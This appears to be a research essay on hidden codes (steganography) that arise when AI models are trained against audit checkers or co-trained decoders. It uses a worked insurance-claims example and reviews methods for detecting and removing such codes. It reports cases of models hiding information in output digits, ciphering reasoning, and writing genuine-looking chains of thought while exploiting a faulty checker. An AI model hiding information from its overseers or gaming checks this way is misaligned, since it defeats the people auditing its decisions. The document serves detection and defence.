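Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to AKOS. The European Commission published the final version of a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026, which sets out how providers can meet the duty. Under the Code, providers attach digitally signed metadata, add an imperceptible watermark, and may also keep fingerprints or logs of their outputs (IPTC, a media standards body, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May says the Code combines several techniques because none is currently sufficient alone.

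The first draft of the Code, reproduced in Diritto Bancario's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), asked for advice on marking short texts and code, and warned that marking very short texts would reduce their quality. A Mondaq summary of a draft describes relying on fingerprints or logs instead where neither metadata nor a watermark is reliable. The law firm PLMJ, writing about the final Code, gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example of a less reliable mechanism.

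A log stores the information outside the text, so it works even when the wording can vary little or not at all. It can prove that the system once produced the string 4481-7302-9956, but not that a particular copy came from the system, since the customer could have typed the same digits. Signed metadata could link a copy to the system, but only while it stays attached to the text.

### Fixed checkers and co-trained decoders

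There is very little direct evidence that audit requirements have produced hidden codes. None of the studies of citations, stated influences or agents' reports described here found one. But these studies were not designed to detect hidden codes, and most tested finished models without training them to satisfy an audit, so their results are only weak evidence that audit requirements don't produce such codes. The closest case is the private code in the loan experiments, where researchers had encouraged the model to signal.

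The failures in these studies are omissions, inventions and citations added afterwards. One possible explanation is that the checker is usually a person, a rule or a frozen model, none of which can learn a new code during training. The easiest way to score well may therefore be to produce an audit trail that merely looks right. If so, private codes are likely only when the decoder is trained alongside the model.

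Experiments support the first half of this explanation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against fixed checkers and compared the rewards with a stronger panel's verdicts. With a weak checker, which had agreed with the panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less. With a checker that had agreed 92 per cent of the time, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close. Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations, without information on whether the sources existed. This model preferred the further-trained models' output 86 per cent of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

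The second half is too strong if it means that a code can arise only with a co-trained decoder. Joint training produced the clearest codes in the digit experiments, but REAL-X's selector also encoded the label under a tight limit, even though its predictor was trained separately. Chu and colleagues could also steer a frozen CycleGAN generator with faint changes to a map.

The amount of information required could explain the difference just as well as the type of checker does. The co-trained systems often had to convey far more than an honest output could hold, whereas most of the audit trails here fell short by only a sentence or a few bits. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train the same model to cite its sources under a fixed checker and under a co-trained one. They could train it twice with each checker, once with a format that has room for every source and once with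 a format that allows only one citation.

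## Finding and relaxing an excessive demand

Developers can often find out before training whether an objective requires more information than an honest output can carry. The check has four steps:

1. Name the intended reader, and write down which differences between outputs that reader notices.
2. Bound the honest capacity. If the reader can tell n outputs apart, it is at most log₂ n bits.
3. Estimate the demand at the loss that training is likely to reach, which may be far lower than the loss the developers need.
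4. List the spare room and every model that could learn to read it.

Exact figures are rarely available for steps 2 and 3, but bounds may be enough. If the demand is at least 30 bits and the capacity is at most 20, the excess is at least 10 bits. Under log loss, the source's entropy minus the target loss gives a lower bound on the demand. Any short output that reaches the target gives an upper bound, like the 12 tokens that were enough to rebuild much of an activation. An upper bound below the capacity is encouraging, but only an honest output that reaches the target proves that an honest solution exists.

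### Twelve reason codes and 200 documents

Suppose an insurer trains a model, the assessor, to review claims using a library of 200 documents. For each claim, the assessor prints one of 12 reason codes and a risk score between 0.000 and 0.999. A claims officer reads the code and the first decimal place of the score, so 0.712 and 0.768 both mean "band 7". To make decisions traceable, the developers train another model, the tracer, to name the document that mattered most, using only the printed code and score. The developers reward the assessor when the tracer is right.

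If every document is equally likely to be the one that mattered, and each of the 12 reason codes stands for a category of 16 or 17 of the 200 documents, then the code carries log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits about the document. Naming the document takes log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. The excess demand is 4.06 bits, the amount needed to pick one document out of about 17.

The score has more than enough spare room to hide the difference, because each of its 10 bands contains 100 printed levels that look the same to the officer, which gives log₂ 100 = 6.64 spare bits. For example, the assessor could number the documents in each category from 0 to 16, then choose a score whose three digits leave that number as the remainder when divided by 17. A suitable score is usually within 0.008 of the true one, so a penalty on inaccurate scores would hardly change. The tracer and the assessor train together, so they can learn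 such a code.

A band indicates risk, so it gives the officer information about the document only if some documents go with riskier claims than others. Even if every band were as informative about the document as possible, the 12 codes and 10 bands make only 120 distinguishable outputs, or 6.91 bits, which is 0.74 bits short of what the objective requires.

Counting outputs can give a stricter limit than comparing bits. The formula used for the twenty roofs gives a minimum of 2.83 bits for naming the right document half the time, which seems to fit in the reason code. But reaching that minimum may require encoding many claims together. With one reason code per claim, the tracer can make only 12 different guesses, so it can be right for at most 12 of the 200 documents, or 6 per cent of claims. If it does better on new claims, the score must be helping to identify the document. Similarly, if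 the tracer's log loss on new claims falls below 4.06 bits, the output must carry more information about the document than the code can.

To fix the design, the developers can first round the score to one decimal place for both the tracer and the officer. They can then reward the assessor only when the tracer recovers the document's category, which takes 3.58 bits. Alternatively, they can have the assessor attach a list of the documents it relied on. The order of three documents in such a list can carry up to 2.6 extra bits, which the developers can remove by sorting the list by document number.

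### Why mutual information is hard to measure

The most direct check after training would be to measure the mutual information between the source and the output and compare it with the honest capacity. This is seldom possible with images or long texts, because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*). For example, if the finest detail in the distribution is a tenth as wide as each variable's range, 20 variables require far more than 10²⁰ samples.

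McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a method guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence and for any distribution, that the mutual information is at least some figure. With N samples, that figure will almost never exceed

2 ln N + 5 nats

For a million samples, this is about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 1,000 bits would take roughly 10¹⁴⁹ samples. This is because a million draws from 150 trillion equally likely values will nearly always all be different, as would draws from a vastly larger set. Samples from the two sources look the same, so a guaranteed figure must also hold for the smaller one.

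Neural estimators also have limits. Many train a network to distinguish true pairs of source and output from mismatched ones. The estimate from one common version, InfoNCE, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With batches of 128, the estimate is at most 7 bits, even if the true figure is 8 bits or the 104,000 that might be hidden in a map.

Abdelaleem and colleagues found that neural estimates can be reliable when a few underlying variables account for the dependence, even with 500 measured variables and only 256 samples. A code for a few roof colours might meet this condition, but a code for a whole photograph probably would not. Their method repeats the estimate on smaller parts of the data and flags inconsistent results. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared several types of estimator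 and found that none was best on every kind of data. They also list sensitivity to small amounts of added noise among the basic difficulties.

McAllester and Stratos's limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution, so developers can avoid much of the problem by building the test data themselves. If they colour twenty roofs at random in synthetic photographs, they know the entropy of the colours exactly, and a decoder's average loss on new photographs then gives a lower bound on how much information the maps carry about the colours. A modest number of photographs is enough to estimate that loss.

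### Information that a particular reader can use

Even an exact value for the mutual information would not reveal who can use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure information relative to a class of predictors, V. For a source X and an output Y, the usable information is

I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

H_V(X|Y) is the lowest average log loss any predictor in V can achieve when predicting X from Y, and H_V(X) is the lowest it can achieve without Y. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y) is ordinary mutual information.

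In the claims example, a reader who uses only the reason code has 3.58 bits of usable information about the document. A tracer that has learned the code hidden in the decimals has 7.64 bits, so the hidden information is 4.06 bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure that gives this difference directly, as the information the full output adds for someone who already has its ordinary meaning.

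Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, provided the predictors in V are not too flexible.

Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, since decrypting a message increases the information that a reader without the key can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not contradict the inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The inequality between demand and honest capacity relies on the data-processing inequality, so usable information cannot replace mutual information there. Usable information is better suited to comparing readers once an output exists.

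The comparison is only as good as the model of the reader. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) proposes choosing V to represent a particular observer, such as a clinician, and suggests basing it on eye-tracking data or expert annotations. An insurer could similarly train a model of the claims officer on officers' past decisions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples, which can be negative when a reader would do better to ignore the input. Auditors could use it to find individual outputs that help the tracer but mislead the officer.

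A low value for one reader may also mean that the reader lacks computing power. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes a later measure, epiplexity, which separates the structure a learner can extract within a computing budget from what still looks like noise to it. A code that looks like noise to an auditor with a small budget could be readable to one with a larger budget.

### Comparing with an honest encoder

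One way to test a trained system is to build an encoder that hides nothing, train a decoder on that encoder's outputs, and measure how well the decoder does. If the system under test does better, its outputs may carry information beyond their ordinary meaning.

For insurance claims, the honest encoder can be a table that gives each document's category, with random digits after the first decimal place of the score. The best possible tracer is then right 6 per cent of the time. For text, the honest outputs could come from people, or from a model never rewarded for reconstruction. The Sentinel that Anwar and colleagues used for the six planted loan codes was a baseline of this kind, trained on 1,500 summaries that contained no code.

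This test gives a false alarm when the baseline is too weak. The system under test may have learned to pick more useful facts, or its decoder may have trained for longer. Some documents may also decide more claims than others. If one document decides 30 per cent of claims, a tracer that always names it is right 30 per cent of the time, so the baseline decoder must also be able to learn these frequencies. The test misses a code that has replaced honest content of equal value, because the total score is then no higher than the baseline.

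### Rewriting the output

In the claims example, a meaning-preserving rewrite can replace the last two digits of the score with random ones. The officer reads the same code and band, but the success rate of a tracer that relied on those digits drops from nearly 100 per cent to 6 per cent. This result would be conclusive, because the insurer knows exactly which parts of the output the officer ignores.

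With text, the boundary between meaning and wording is less clear. Performance may fall because the rewrite removed facts, as it did in some of the loan summaries, or because the decoder had little training on the new style. Automatic checks of a rewrite's faithfulness can also be wrong. A model trained to recognize when one sentence implies another gave a 97.6 per cent probability that one of Denamganaï's deliberately false descriptions followed from the true one. A judging model that compared pairs of true descriptions picked the same one in both orders only 28 per cent of the time, because it favoured whichever came first. Denamganaï therefore kept a false description only if the judge rejected it in both orders.

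Researchers can tell a lost code from this kind of damage by rewriting honest outputs in the same way and comparing the two drops in performance. This test will still miss a code carried by meaning, as happened with two codes in the loan experiments.

Anwar and colleagues describe a more elaborate version of the test, which Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic paraphrased chains of thought that had led to correct answers, then trained one copy of the original base model on the paraphrases and another on the unaltered chains. If both copies do equally well, any code in the chains was supposedly unnecessary. Anwar and colleagues object that equal results could also mean that the code survived paraphrasing, or that neither copy had learned to use it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed useful reasoning.

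### Fresh readers and late decoders

Two kinds of decoder that never train with the encoder can help show what its outputs contain. A fresh reader, which has not trained on saved outputs either, shows what they convey by ordinary meaning. A late decoder, trained on saved outputs after the encoder is finished, shows what else they contain. If the late decoder can identify the documents and the fresh reader cannot, the outputs probably contain a code.

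The late decoder matters because a co-trained model can make information seem to be gone when it is still there. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a text encoder to remove a demographic attribute, using an adversary that tried to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49 per cent, about as good as guessing. A new network with the same design, trained on the finished encoder's outputs, reached 56 per cent. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem, using logistic regression as the late decoder.

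A fresh reader gives a false alarm if it is less capable than the co-trained decoder or unfamiliar with the subject. Trying several readers of increasing ability helps, since a gap caused by lack of ability should shrink as ability increases. However, a very capable reader may work out the code. When Anwar and colleagues gave an ordinary model more time to think about the coin-flip reasoning, it worked out the codewords more often. Extra thinking time helps with decoding, but it makes the text seem more readable than it would be to a person.

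A reader from the same family as the encoder can also miss a code. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, other readers based on GPT-4.1 showed a smaller disadvantage than readers based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that related models may share habits that help with decoding, though stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the difference. Late decoders may need more data than the auditors have, and a high score does not distinguish hidden information from openly stated information.

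### Varying the size of the output

Developers can also retrain the system with outputs of different sizes. The most informative experiment varies the spare room and keeps the honest capacity fixed. For the claims system, developers would print the score to one, two or three decimal places. If the reason code and the band stay honest, the tracer's best possible accuracy is as follows.

| Decimal places printed | Spare levels per band | Best possible accuracy (%) |
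|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |

The officer learns the same amount in every row, so a rise in accuracy indicates that the assessor is using the extra decimals. Increasing the number of reason codes tests whether the tracer relies only on the codes. If it does, its best accuracy rises from 6 per cent with 12 codes to 25 per cent with 50. A tracer that is nearly always right with 12 codes must also be using other information.

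Text is harder to vary in this way, because a longer text has more room for both facts and codes. A longer chain of thought also lets the model do more computation, which can improve its answers even if readers learn nothing more from the text. Better performance with longer outputs is therefore weak evidence of a code. The experiment can also miss a code that needs only a few words, since it may fit at every length. Each length requires another training run, and differences between runs can hide a small effect.

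### Six ways to change the objective

The table applies six remedies to the original claims system, one at a time.

| Remedy | Change to the claims system | Excess left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the target | Stop rewarding improvement once the tracer's log loss reaches 4.1 bits | 0 |
| Score only what the reader needs | Ask the tracer for the document's category | 0 |
| Enlarge the output | Give each of the 200 documents its own reason code | 0 |
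| Add a declared side channel | Print the document's number in a separate field | 0 |
| Freeze or replace the decoder | Use a tracer trained only on honest outputs | 4.06 |
| Penalize departure from ordinary usage | Charge for scores that differ from those of an assessor trained without a tracer | 4.06 |

Lowering the target is the easiest change, but it leaves the model free to choose which information to drop, and the reader may need that information. Scoring only what the reader needs avoids this. In their study of monitoring chains of thought, Anwar and colleagues tested a reward of +1 when a fixed monitor correctly judged from the chain whether the output had some property, such as cheating on a test, and −1 otherwise. That judgement requires at most one bit of information. But someone has to decide in advance which properties matter and supply the correct answers.

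Enlarging the output helps only if the intended reader uses the added part. An officer who knows 12 reason codes may not learn 200, and the extra codes would then add spare room instead of honest capacity. A side channel keeps the main output short and lets the officer look up the document when a customer appeals. It works best if the assessor gains nothing by also hiding the document's number in the score, so the developers should still round the score.

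Freezing the decoder prevents it from learning a new code, but the encoder may learn to exploit the decoder's existing weaknesses. In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a model worked on mathematics problems under a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. A separate monitor read the model's chains of thought for signs of cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

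Replacing the decoder makes it harder to rely on one model's habits. Tandem training, which Anwar and colleagues attribute to West and colleagues (2025), occasionally replaces part of a strong model's reasoning with text from a frozen, weaker model. The strong model therefore learns to write reasoning that the weaker one can continue. Its performance falls, but it still outperforms the weaker model alone.

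Penalties for unusual language have a similar trade-off. A weak penalty discourages a code without preventing it, while a strong one may also prevent useful changes. In the claims system, a penalty large enough to stop the assessor from moving a score by only 0.008 would leave it little freedom to improve its scores. For text, like the KL penalty on natural language autoencoders, such a penalty does little against a code made of fluent sentences.

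### Why blocking one channel can open another

If the insurer rounds the score but still rewards the tracer for naming the exact document, the 6.64 spare bits are gone, but the excess demand is still 4.06 bits. The assessor can then raise its reward by changing the band. Moving the score by at most one band usually gives it three values to choose from, enough to distinguish three documents in each category. The tracer's accuracy could then rise from 6 to about 18 per cent. Using all ten bands as labels would raise it to 60 per cent, but the labels would have nothing to do with risk.

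The new code is worse for the officer than the original because it produces wrong risk bands, whereas the hidden decimals changed a part of the score that the officer ignored. A strong enough penalty on wrong bands could stop this, but the assessor might then print a false reason code for some claims if that carried a smaller penalty. In general, training favours whichever remaining change lowers the loss most for the penalty it incurs. Closing the channel with the lowest penalty can move the information to one with a higher penalty, or result in the model no longer recovering it.

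Experiments suggest that information can also remain available to readers that a defence was not designed to stop. Adding noise during CycleGAN's training weakened the hidden signal in its maps but did not remove it. Xu and colleagues examined methods that hide attributes such as race or gender from a particular class of predictor. On three datasets, these methods worked well against the predictors used in training but failed against other kinds.

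Relaxing the demand should come before any attempt to block the channel, because it removes the reward for sending the extra information. Blocking is still worthwhile afterwards, because a code can arise even when the objective doesn't demand too much, and a model trained under the old objective may keep using a code that is no longer rewarded. For example, if the insurer asks only for the document's category, a correct reason code gives the tracer everything it needs. The assessor then gains nothing by changing the risk band, and the insurer can round the score without causing the assessor to move the information elsewhere.
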